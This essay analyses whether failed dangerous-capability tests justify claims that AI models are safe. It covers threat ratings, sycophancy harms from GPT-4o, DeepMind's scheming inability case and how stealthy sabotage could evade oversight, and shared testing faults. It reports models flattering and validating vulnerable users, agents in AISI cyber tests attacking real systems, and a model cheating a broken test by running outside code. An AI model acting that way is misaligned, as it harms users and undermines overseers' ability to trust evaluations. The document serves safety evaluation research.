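| Threat | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Anthropic, Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High, but not Critical | Uncertain for known weapons; not crossed for novel ones |
| Cyberattack | Critical | No threshold, but restricted release |
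| Automated AI research | High, but not Critical | Not crossed, with reduced confidence |
| Sabotage by the model | No tracked threshold | Crossed; overall risk judged very low |

Anthropic became more cautious after April. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also saw signs that AI was speeding up its research. In September it released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes additional safeguards that block certain tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

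OpenAI's ratings suggest that cyber ability has moved ahead of other dangerous abilities relative to the company's thresholds, although OpenAI did not make its Critical thresholds equally hard to reach. The ratings also give a developer mixed results, since a model passes some tests of dangerous ability and fails others.

### Reasoning from mixed results

A failed test rules out only the routes that need whatever the model lacked, and evaluators often don't know what that was. If the model succeeds, it has every ability the tested route requires, so it can also take any other route that needs only those abilities at the same or a lower level.

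Suppose a tested route requires abilities A, B and C, and an untested route requires A, B and D. An evaluator gives the model a 50% chance of having each ability, independently. Before the test, the model has a 12.5% chance of completing the untested route. If it passes the test, it must have A and B, so the chance rises to 50%. If it fails, the chance falls only to about 7%, since C may have been the only ability missing.

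The difference depends on how capable the model was likely to be. If the evaluator starts by giving the model a 90% chance of having each ability, its chance of managing the untested route is about 73%. Success raises this to 90%, and failure lowers it to 27%. Failure now changes the estimate more than success does, but 27% is still much too high to support a claim that the model is safe.

Now suppose that evaluators also test a route that requires A, B and E. The model again starts with a 50% chance of having each ability, and it passes the first test but fails this one. The first result shows that it has A and B, so it must lack E. The failure therefore leaves its chance of managing the untested route at 50%, the same as after the first test alone, even though the failed and untested routes share most of their requirements.

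Mythos Preview's results had a similar pattern. Its success at cyberattacks showed that it could program, reason through long problems and work with little help. Experts attributed its failure on novel weapons largely to poor scientific judgment. That failure is some evidence that it would also fail at other routes to harm that require the same judgment, but not that it would fail at routes that mainly require programming and persistence.

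## Can an untested threat be easier than the tested ones?

Developers could defend premise 4, the claim that no untested route is easier than the tested ones, with the *easiest-first argument*. They would test the threats they expect to become possible first. A model that fails at these should fail at everything harder, just as a high jumper who can't clear 1.5 metres doesn't need a trial at 2 metres.

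Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest threat models, but they apply this advice only to cyberattacks. Extending it to all hazards would require a complete list of threats and a reliable ranking of them by difficulty. OpenAI believes that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm. That would make a complete list possible, but OpenAI could still have left something off its own list.

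A single ranking of threats by difficulty also has to hold for every model. Suppose one model converses well but programs badly, and another does the reverse. Fraud by conversation is easier with the first and fraud by malicious software is easier with the second, so neither threat is easier with every model.

### What OpenAI tested in GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, did poorly on most of its dangerous capability evaluations, and people later alleged that it caused harms those evaluations did not measure. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rates the model in four categories on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. Under the rules at the time, OpenAI could release a model rated Medium or below.

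| Category | Rating | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Solved 19% of high-school, 0% of university and 1% of professional hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each |
| Biological threats | Low | Scored 69% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting |
| Model autonomy | Low | Completed none of 100 trials of tasks involved in copying itself and acquiring resources |
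| Persuasion | Borderline Medium | Beat professional human writers in three of 12 comparisons, but not overall |

The model could do parts of the autonomy tasks, such as logging in to a virtual machine, but it spent much of its time correcting simple mistakes. OpenAI also compared how well experts and novices could answer questions about creating a biological threat when they had help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse dangerous requests.

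The hacking results suggest that tasks may be hard to rank by difficulty even within one domain, because a task that people find harder is not always harder for a model. GPT-4o solved a slightly larger share of the professional challenges than of the university ones. The difference may be chance, since there were only 172 challenges in all and 1% of the professional ones is at most two.

GPT-4o reached Medium only in persuasion, so by OpenAI's own ratings persuasion was the threat closest to becoming real, although the thresholds in the four categories may not have been equally demanding. Eight months later, the company stopped tracking it, as *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported on 16 April 2025. OpenAI chose its categories by criteria such as severity; if it had tested the easiest threats first, it would have had a reason to keep persuasion.

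### The update of April 2025

Nine days after that report, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

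The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it, but people would also like a model that had learned to please them too much. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

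No test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, but sycophancy put the user at risk. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the process.

OpenAI had already identified a related hazard in general terms. During testing in 2024, it noticed users talking to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it, with remarks such as "This is our last day together," and it planned to study emotional reliance further. But it had set no threshold for emotional reliance and did not test for it before releases.

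More hacking or biology tests would probably not have exposed the change, because the update altered how the model tended to respond, not its ability in either field. The *demand* of this route (the kind and level of ability it requires) is also low. OpenAI's persuasion tests measured whether GPT-4o could change people's political opinions, but a sycophantic model only has to agree with what someone already believes, which GPT-4o could do easily.

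### Research and lawsuits on delusion and self-harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users might be vulnerable. In a given week, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculates that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These rough estimates count users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT has harmed them, and any population that large includes many such people.

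OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare GPT-4o's answers in difficult conversations with those of an updated GPT-5. The clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5 when the user showed signs of severe mental illness, and 52% fewer when the subject was suicide or self-harm. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-4o handled such conversations worse than it needed to, but it did not measure whether anyone became ill or died as a result.

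Plaintiffs have made that stronger claim in court. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

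By 1 December, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The claims remain allegations, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Some of the suits may not concern the April update, which was available for only a few days.

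### Severity and reach

A defender of the easiest-first argument can reply that none of this is severe harm as safety frameworks define it. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company set it high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and it has other safety measures for lesser harms. Thirty-three lawsuits are far fewer than thousands of deaths, so on present evidence GPT-4o does not refute an inability argument about severe harm.

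But a product with enough users could pass the bar even if it put each of them at very little risk. Suppose a chatbot caused 2,000 deaths. That would be one in 500 users if it had a million users, but only one in 400,000 if it had 800 million. By the formula for a run of failures, ruling out a risk that small at 95% confidence would mean following about 1.2 million users without finding one death that the chatbot had caused, which no developer could do before release.

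These numbers are invented, and chatbots could on balance prevent deaths. OpenAI trains its models to direct people in distress to crisis lines, friends and professionals. A chatbot that prevented one death for every 400,000 users would save 2,000 lives with the same number of users. More users multiply the model's average effect, so they can make up for its low skill only if that effect is harmful.

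A company also has time to act when harm builds up across many conversations. OpenAI saw the problem with the April update within two days of finishing the rollout, and changed the model's instructions that night. Having time to act is a good reason to treat such harm differently from the release of a pathogen, but a weaker one when the harm is hard to notice. It does not apply to an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

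The legal definitions don't clearly cover scattered deaths either. In OpenAI's framework for European and Californian rules, the lower bar is more than 50 deaths from a single incident. A thousand deaths in a thousand separate conversations might never count as one incident. The framework also describes harmful manipulation mainly in terms of influence operations and election interference, which are deliberate campaigns, whereas nobody intended the sycophancy of April 2025.

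### Routes that depend on something other than skill

Inability is only one of the four categories of argument that a model is safe in Clymer and colleagues' paper. Under OpenAI's framework, a developer could also argue that the model lacks the permissions it would need to cause harm, or that only trustworthy people can use it.

These arguments involve different obstacles. A route to harm is *skill-limited* if the model's lack of ability prevents the harm. It is *access-limited* if the model or its user has enough skill but lacks the necessary materials, equipment or permissions. Other routes are blocked because people do not trust the model enough, too few people use it, or the model does not tend to behave in the harmful way.

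| What prevents the harm | Example of a harm | What could remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | An AI system breaks into a company's network unaided | A more capable model or better tools |
| Lack of access | An AI agent deletes a company's records | An employee gives the agent permission to edit them |
| Lack of trust | A patient stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice | Patients come to rely on the chatbot |
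| Too few users | Slightly bad advice injures thousands of people | The product becomes popular |
| The model's tendencies | A chatbot encourages a user's delusion | A change in training |

A failed skill test is useful evidence about the harm in the first row but little evidence about the others. Hacking tests, for example, measure whether a model can get into a system without permission. An agent that already has the password doesn't need to hack in. GPT-4o solved almost none of the advanced hacking challenges, but it could log in to machines for which it had credentials.

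A model's tendencies can change with little change in its skills. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The August 2025 version met the company's guidelines 27% of the time. An update released in October met them 92% of the time, after OpenAI had trained the model to recognise distress and respond to it differently. If a sycophantic version of a model and an ordinary one would fail a hacking test equally often, failing the test does not change the probability that the model is sycophantic.

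Access, trust and scale can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI requires a new assessment when it significantly changes the conditions of use, for example by letting users retrain a model or by adding major features. That rule is sensible for access, but the new assessment covers the same tracked abilities as before, and OpenAI's examples of changes that would trigger one don't include growth in the number of users.

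OpenAI has since begun to test some of these harms directly. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public benchmark of realistic mental health conversations, which the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. These tests measure how a model responds to ordinary users, whereas dangerous capability evaluations measure the most a model can do.

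### When the easiest-first argument works

The argument is sound when two routes are the same except that one has an added step. Suppose that route A is breaking into a company's network, and route B is breaking in and then destroying the backups. Anyone who completes B has also completed A, so

P(B) = P(A) × P(destroying the backups, given a successful break-in) ≤ P(A).

If tests put an upper limit of 10% on the model's chance of completing A, the same limit applies to B, however easy it is to destroy backups. The evaluator doesn't need to test B or to know anything else about it.

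This works only if the user, tools, permissions and time are the same on both routes. The added step must also leave the other steps just as hard. If an attacker first tricks an employee into revealing a password, the attack has one more step, but the model may now be able to enter a network it could not have broken into without the password. Finally, the attacker must be unable to do the part the model failed at.

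A similar argument applies when two routes have the same steps but one requires more skill. OpenAI divides cyber capability into three tiers. The second includes automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The third includes a model attacking hardened targets with entirely new strategies when given only a general goal. A model that cannot attack the easier targets with familiar methods is very unlikely to succeed against the harder ones with new methods.

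Developers can often find pairs like these within a domain, but seldom across domains. Encouraging a delusion isn't part of carrying out a cyberattack, so a model's failure at cyberattacks doesn't limit how likely it is to encourage delusions.

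## Can one missing ability rule out many untested threats?

The added-step argument applies a finding about one route to one other route. A missing ability could rule out a whole class of routes, including routes nobody has described. For example, every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, so a group that cannot get any cannot build a nuclear weapon of any design.

Applied to an AI model, the *missing-ability argument* runs as follows:

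1. Every route in some class requires ability X at level L or higher.
2. The model's level of X is below L.
3. Nothing else can make up the shortfall.

Therefore every route in the class is closed.

In the earlier notation, d(r, X) is at least L for every route r in the class, while a(X), the level that the model and its user together have, is less than L. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Evaluators don't need a random sample of hazards or a common scale of difficulty for hacking and manipulation. This argument is therefore the strongest way to defend premise 3 of the general argument, which says that every untested route either resembles a tested one or needs an ability that the model lacks.

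A failed test supports the claim that the model's level of X is below L, but only if evaluators brought out the model's full ability. To rule out untested threats, they also have to show that those threats require X, that L is the minimum level required, and that nothing else can supply X.

### Necessity, level and substitution

The claim that every route needs X is false if even one route doesn't. Examining known routes cannot fully establish the claim. If evaluators drew 59 routes at random and all of them needed X, up to 5% of all routes might still not need it, by the same formula that applies to a run of failed tests. The claim about fissile material is stronger because physics explains why every design needs it. Evaluators seldom have such an explanation for an ability like planning or deception.

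People may also judge what a task requires by how a person would do it. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) warns against assuming that AI systems have human-like combinations of abilities, because they don't share our evolutionary history or development. Its main concern is that an employer might give a system a task with a "hidden" demand that the system cannot meet. For an inability argument, the more dangerous mistake is to list a demand that the system can avoid. For example, an AI agent might find a weakness in a network by trying thousands of configurations, without the understanding of the network that a person might need.

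An evaluator can make an ability necessary by definition, by defining a class that includes only the routes to harm that require it. But this doesn't show how many dangerous routes require that ability. A chatbot needs little skill to encourage a delusion, so most classes defined this way would exclude that route.

L has to be the lowest level of X that any route in the class requires. Suppose three routes require X at levels 3, 4 and 5, and an evaluator sets L at the average, which is 4. A model at level 3.5 then appears safe, although it has enough X for the easiest route. A route that nobody has thought of may require even less, so evaluators need a reason to believe that no route could require less than L.

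Many things can supply an ability the model lacks, including a skilled user, a second model, software, or information left within the model's reach. Many attacks have many steps, but a model's inability to carry out long tasks without help may not rule them out, because a user can divide a long task into short ones and give them to the model one at a time.

A developer can avoid the problem of human help by restricting the class to threats the model carries out entirely alone, but the conclusion then doesn't cover what a person could do with the model's help.

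### A route with one weak step

Suppose a route has three steps. The model succeeds at the first step 90% of the time. If it gets that far, it succeeds at the second step 80% of the time, and then at the third 5% of the time. Its chance of completing the route in one attempt is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.036, or 3.6%.

An evaluator who ran ten trials would have a 69% chance of seeing only failures, and might then conclude that the model lacks the ability the third step requires.

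If a human can reliably do the third step, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The same model can therefore be harmless in a novice's hands and very useful to a specialist who can do only the third step.

Repeated attempts can also make up for a weak ability. If 50 attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.036)^50 ≈ 0.84, or 84%.

This matters most when failure has few consequences. Someone sending fraudulent emails can try again at once, but a failed laboratory procedure may use up scarce materials, and a failed break-in may alert the target.

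The attempts may also all fail for the same reason. Suppose the model always succeeds at the third step against 5% of targets and never succeeds against the rest. Fifty attempts against one randomly chosen target would then have at most a 5% chance of producing any success. Fifty attempts against different targets would still have an 84% chance. An attacker who will accept any victim can therefore do much more with a weak ability than one who needs a particular victim.

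The argument works best when the ability is almost completely absent. The table holds the first two steps fixed and varies how often the third succeeds. The last column gives the number of attempts, all failures, that evaluators would need to show with 95% confidence that the third step's success rate is no higher than the one listed.

| Success rate at the third step | Chance of completing the route once | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts | Failed trials of the third step needed |
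|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 84% | 59 |
| 0.5% | 0.36% | 17% | 598 |
| 0.05% | 0.036% | 1.8% | 5,990 |

OpenAI's 30 trials per evaluation would not be enough even for the first row. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing easier versions of the step, which would take fewer trials but requires a reliable way to compare their difficulty with that of the original step.

### Measuring abilities and demands on the same scale

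In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that could help with this comparison. *Nature* published the work in 2026. ADeLe describes tasks and models on the same 18 scales, so evaluators can compare what a task requires with what a model can do.

Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to a top category of "5 or above". A puzzle about where someone will look for an object that another person secretly moved might score 4 for understanding other people's beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

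The researchers wrote a scoring guide for each scale, with examples for every level. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used the guides to score 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its scores correlated at 0.86 on average with the levels five people had agreed on.

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the researchers:

1. Take the items at each level of demand on that scale, leaving out any item that makes a higher demand on another scale.
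2. Calculate the share of the remaining items at each level that the model answers correctly.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve through these shares, so that success falls as demand rises.
4. Read off the level at which the model would succeed half the time. This is its ability.

For knowledge of natural science, 3,785 items remained after the first step. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability, estimated from the curve, was 4.3. If the researchers added many copies of the hardest items, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. The ability estimate also doesn't depend on which other models they test, unlike the factors that researchers extract from tables of benchmark scores.

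The 18 abilities make up the model's *ability profile*. Zhou and colleagues give a simplified example with four abilities, which illustrates the missing-ability argument for a single task. A model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low, and its high third ability doesn't make up for that.

### Why a shortfall does not guarantee failure

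The inequality between a(X) and L treats ability as a sharp limit, but ADeLe defines it as the level at which a model succeeds half the time. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set out the standard formula for curves of this kind:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(ability − demand))),

where *s* is the steepness of the curve. If *s* is 1, a model that is one level short succeeds 27% of the time, and one that is three levels short succeeds about 5% of the time. If *s* is 3, the model needs to be only one level short for its success rate to fall to about 5%. An evaluator therefore has to know how quickly success declines, as well as how far the model falls short.

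Software around the model can reduce the shortfall. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) studied coding agents, which combine a language model with a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. The study represented an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the model and one for the scaffold, and the sum predicted the results of new combinations very well. Suppose the weak third step in the earlier example lies on a curve with *s* = 1. A scaffold that added two levels would raise the success rate at that step from 5% to about 28%, and the chance of completing the route from 3.6% to about 20%.

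A model may also fail a test because of its tendencies. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that a system with strong communication skills may do badly at a persuasion task if it has little tendency to manipulate people. They pushed models from six families towards or away from particular tendencies, such as avoiding risk, and found that tendencies and abilities together predicted results better than either did alone. A user who changed a tendency in the same way could remove an obstacle that an evaluator had mistaken for a missing ability.

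### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a new task's demand scores predict a model's success. For each of 15 models, they trained a statistical predictor on the 18 scores and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They judged each predictor by the chance that it would rate an item the model got right above one the model got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect prediction would score 1.

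The predictor's average score was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unseen tasks, and 0.75 on entirely unseen benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. In the original preprint, the predictor scored 0.85 for GPT-4o on unfamiliar tasks, but that score measures ranking rather than the share of correct predictions.

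This is good evidence that researchers can learn something about an untested task from the abilities it requires. Predictors that used only six of the scales did about as well as those that used all of them, so a few abilities explain much of the variation in success on ordinary benchmarks. But an ability can be a good predictor without being necessary. A missing-ability argument also needs a reliable prediction about each route in the class, and given a success and a failure from an unfamiliar benchmark, the predictor rated the failure as more likely to succeed about a quarter of the time.

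The predictions were least reliable for models that reason at length before answering, which included the strongest models in the study. On unfamiliar benchmarks, scores fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. One reason is that the benchmarks had few items too hard for the best models, which still succeeded fairly often at level 5. The researchers assumed that success reaches zero at level 20 when they fitted the curves, so ability estimates above 5 depend partly on that assumption.

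The ADeLe Team, which maintains the method, acknowledges that the first version predates much stronger models and agents. That version covers only written tasks, mostly factual questions. Evaluators would need new test items and probably new scales to use the method to judge whether an agent can carry out a cyberattack.

If they had them, an evaluator could write down an untested route, divide it into steps, score each step and compare the scores with the model's profile. This would improve on an expert's impression that two routes are similar, because it would show which ability the model lacks and by how much.

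However, ADeLe's scoring guides apply to written tasks, so nobody can score a route that nobody has identified. Even if ADeLe showed that every listed route requires logical reasoning at level 5 or above, an unlisted route might not. To rule out unidentified routes, the evaluator needs an independent reason why every route in the class must require reasoning at that level.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

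Google DeepMind made an argument of this form in 2025 about *scheming*, the covert pursuit of unintended goals. DeepMind claimed that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. The first was stealth, or acting without overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The second was at least basic *situational awareness*, the model's knowledge of its own circumstances and ability to use that knowledge.

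DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on proxy tasks for both abilities and concluded that it did not have the required combination. If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it, so the argument could still hold even if one set of tests was wrong.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a three-month review of this argument by six people, each working about one day a week. They praised the argument's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests, but found problems with necessity, level and substitution.

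The main evidence offered against the claim that stealth is necessary came from two accidents. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, and neither required anyone to hide anything.

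CrowdStrike is the better example because the Knight Capital loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as the financial threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could reply that neither accident involved scheming. That would be a fair defence of a claim limited to scheming, but the main claim in DeepMind's diagram was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. The accidents also matter for the narrower claim, because if one faulty change can pass ordinary checks by accident, a deliberate saboteur might need only to make one harmful change look like a mistake.

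The reviewers also wrote their own scenarios, including one in which a coding assistant changes how a cloud service directs its traffic. The change passes automated checks and a human approves it, but it later causes a widespread outage that affects payment companies, airlines and hospitals. The reviewers judged that the assistant would need only the ability to write and change code, though stealth and situational awareness would help. The scenario is hypothetical, but a plausible exception is enough to put the burden of proof back on DeepMind.

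### The required level and the proxy tests

DeepMind set the required level of stealth by comparing AI systems with human employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. The reviewers considered this an intuitive analogy with little evidence behind it. DeepMind had noted that an AI system might act faster than people can respond, have more opportunities to cause harm, or write code too complex for its overseers to understand. Any of these would reduce the stealth it needs.

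The comparison also makes L depend on the strength of the company's oversight. L is lower for someone who runs the same model with fewer checks, so a failed stealth test would support a weaker conclusion there.

A model's surroundings can also supply some of the missing abilities. A model with little situational awareness may get the facts it needs from its instructions, stored notes from earlier sessions or documents an employee shares. Software that links many harmless-looking actions may produce a harmful result that no single action would reveal. The reviewers divided a realistic deployment into 11 components, including memory, tools and human reviewers, and found that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model.

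The reviewers judged the proxy tests by asking how much more likely the results would be if the model lacked an ability than if it had the ability. They found "moderate confirmation" that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked them in real use. They gave no numbers, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

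These verdicts are also judgements, but the distinction behind them is sound. A model might fail an artificial task because the task is too hard, is too specific, or also requires another ability. DeepMind itself had raised the first two possibilities.

The stealth and awareness results were also not fully independent, because both came from the same kind of proxy test. A flaw common to the tests could make the model appear to lack both abilities. Partly for this reason, the reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both, rather than treat either failure as sufficient.

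Later models may gain an ability that today's models lack. Situational awareness makes AI agents more useful, and stealth draws on planning and creativity, which developers are also trying to improve. DeepMind expected its argument to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state which observations would invalidate the argument sooner.

### The proposal to drop the inability branch

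Some of the same researchers later tried to use DeepMind's argument in a different setting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) describes a hypothetical robotics company that wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people. The company must show that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000.

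It counts a loss of more than $10 million or a single death as unacceptable, a much lower threshold than the $1 billion that the reviewers had assumed for severe harm. There are more ways to cause the smaller harm, and the easiest may require less skill. Evidence that a model cannot cause a global catastrophe does not rule out that it could write code that injures one factory worker.

The researchers at first kept DeepMind's inability argument as one of three branches in the company's safety case. They then tested four simplifications in the case that might be false in detail but accurate enough for the decision. One was the assumption that a model without stealth and situational awareness cannot cause unacceptable harm. None of the four qualified. They also noticed that their case relied on an argument they described elsewhere as flawed, and they expect to remove the inability branch from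 any future version.

This shows how poorly the argument transfers to a new setting. It is not evidence that a real deployment would fail, because the company is fictional and the case is unfinished. The researchers think that a true inability argument, with no assumptions about oversight, would be very useful to companies that build products on other developers' models. But they doubt that such arguments will remain possible for the most capable systems, and cite the break-in at Hugging Face.

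The revised case follows the usual practice in safety engineering and makes a separate argument for each pathway to harm, such as faulty product code or direct action on the company's own systems. It therefore needs a complete list of pathways, which the missing-ability argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

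## Can one testing fault hide ability in every domain?

Premise 2 of the general argument states that a model's failures reflect real inability. The same team may test the model in every domain, with the same tools and computing budget, and a fault in any of these could lower the scores in all four domains. Four failures are therefore weaker evidence for the premise than they would be if they could only be misleading through four separate testing mistakes, which would be an unlikely coincidence. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming argument had a similar worry about two abilities that DeepMind had measured with one kind of proxy test.

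### Four failures with one cause

In an invented example, an evaluator gives a model a 30% chance of being capable, meaning dangerous in all four tested domains, and a 70% chance of being dangerous in none. Each test misses a capable model 20% of the time, and an incapable model always fails. If the misses are independent, a capable model fails all four tests with probability 0.2^4, or 0.0016. Four failures therefore lower the chance that the model is capable to

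0.3 × 0.0016 / (0.3 × 0.0016 + 0.7) ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07%.

If there is also a 10% chance of a shared fault that makes every test miss, a capable model fails all four with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0016, or about 0.101. After four failures, the chance that the model is capable is about 4.2%, some 60 times higher than it would be without the possible shared fault.

| Failed tests | Chance the model is capable, independent misses | The same, with a 10% chance of a shared fault |
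|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 0.07% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 0.000004% | 4.1% |

Testing more domains cannot bring the figure in the last column below 4.1%, because a capable model affected by the fault fails every test. Making the fault less likely lowers the figure much more. If the fault's probability were 1% instead of 10%, the figure after four failures would be 0.5%.

If the model passes even one test, no fault can have hidden its ability in every domain. A narrower fault could still hide its ability in the other three domains, for example if the evaluators had good tools only for hacking.

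When true abilities are correlated across domains, each failed test is more informative about the other domains. Errors shared across tests make every failure less informative, but they can produce the same row of low scores.

### Lower bounds and provisional upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with better prompts, tools or training, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out its best performance.

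Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, it exploited 5% of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data beyond the memory set aside for it. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with some of the skills for a dangerous task may pick up the rest from material in its prompt, so even failing tests of the component skills doesn't prove that it can't do the task.

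A defender of inability arguments can reply that a developer worried about misuse only needs to know the most that attackers are likely to get out of a model, not the most it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, provided evaluators are better than attackers at finding and using dangerous abilities. But in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that evaluators were missing some of these abilities. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and the means to retrain it. They lose these advantages if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it.

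A safety margin can allow for some of what the evaluators missed. The new scaffold multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's odds of success at the first attempt by about 47. To keep the success rate on a dangerous task below 5% even after an improvement of that size, a developer would need a rate below about 0.11% in testing. By the formula for a run of failures, showing this at 95% confidence would take about 2,650 consecutive failures.

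Strong elicitation and a wide margin can together support a provisional upper bound. For example, the developer could claim that nobody with a certain budget is likely to raise the model's success rate above 5% before the next assessment. This claim is reasonable for amateurs but harder to defend for governments and open-weight models.

The reply also works less well for an AI system that pursues harmful goals of its own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a system might use abilities that no human evaluator had brought out, so comparing evaluators with human attackers would not settle the question.

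### Small budgets and restricted tools

A limit on computing time can hide ability wherever tasks are long. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a task in each hour it works. An evaluator who stops it after five hours has only about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, but an attacker who pays for 50 hours has about a 64% chance. If the evaluator applies the same limit to tests in biology, cyberattack and AI research, failures in all three may have the same cause.

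Companies may also put too little effort into elicitation. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic underestimate their models' abilities for this reason, and that they disclose too little for outsiders to judge by how much. If that is right, readers of a company's report cannot tell how likely a shared fault is.

Making tests safer can make them less realistic. AISI used to give models internet access in cyber tests because real attackers have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that some agents used that access against real people and systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and resumed most of its testing around the end of September. The controls were necessary, but a model that fails without open internet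 access might succeed with it. The same restriction could affect tests in any domain where a model needs to look things up or download software.

Some failures happen because the test is broken. AISI once set up a cyber test incorrectly, and no model could have solved it. Staff noticed after a model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service, which triggered a security alert. If the model had given up instead, the result would have looked like an ordinary failure. Evaluators can guard against this by first confirming that a person, or a model of known ability, can complete the test.

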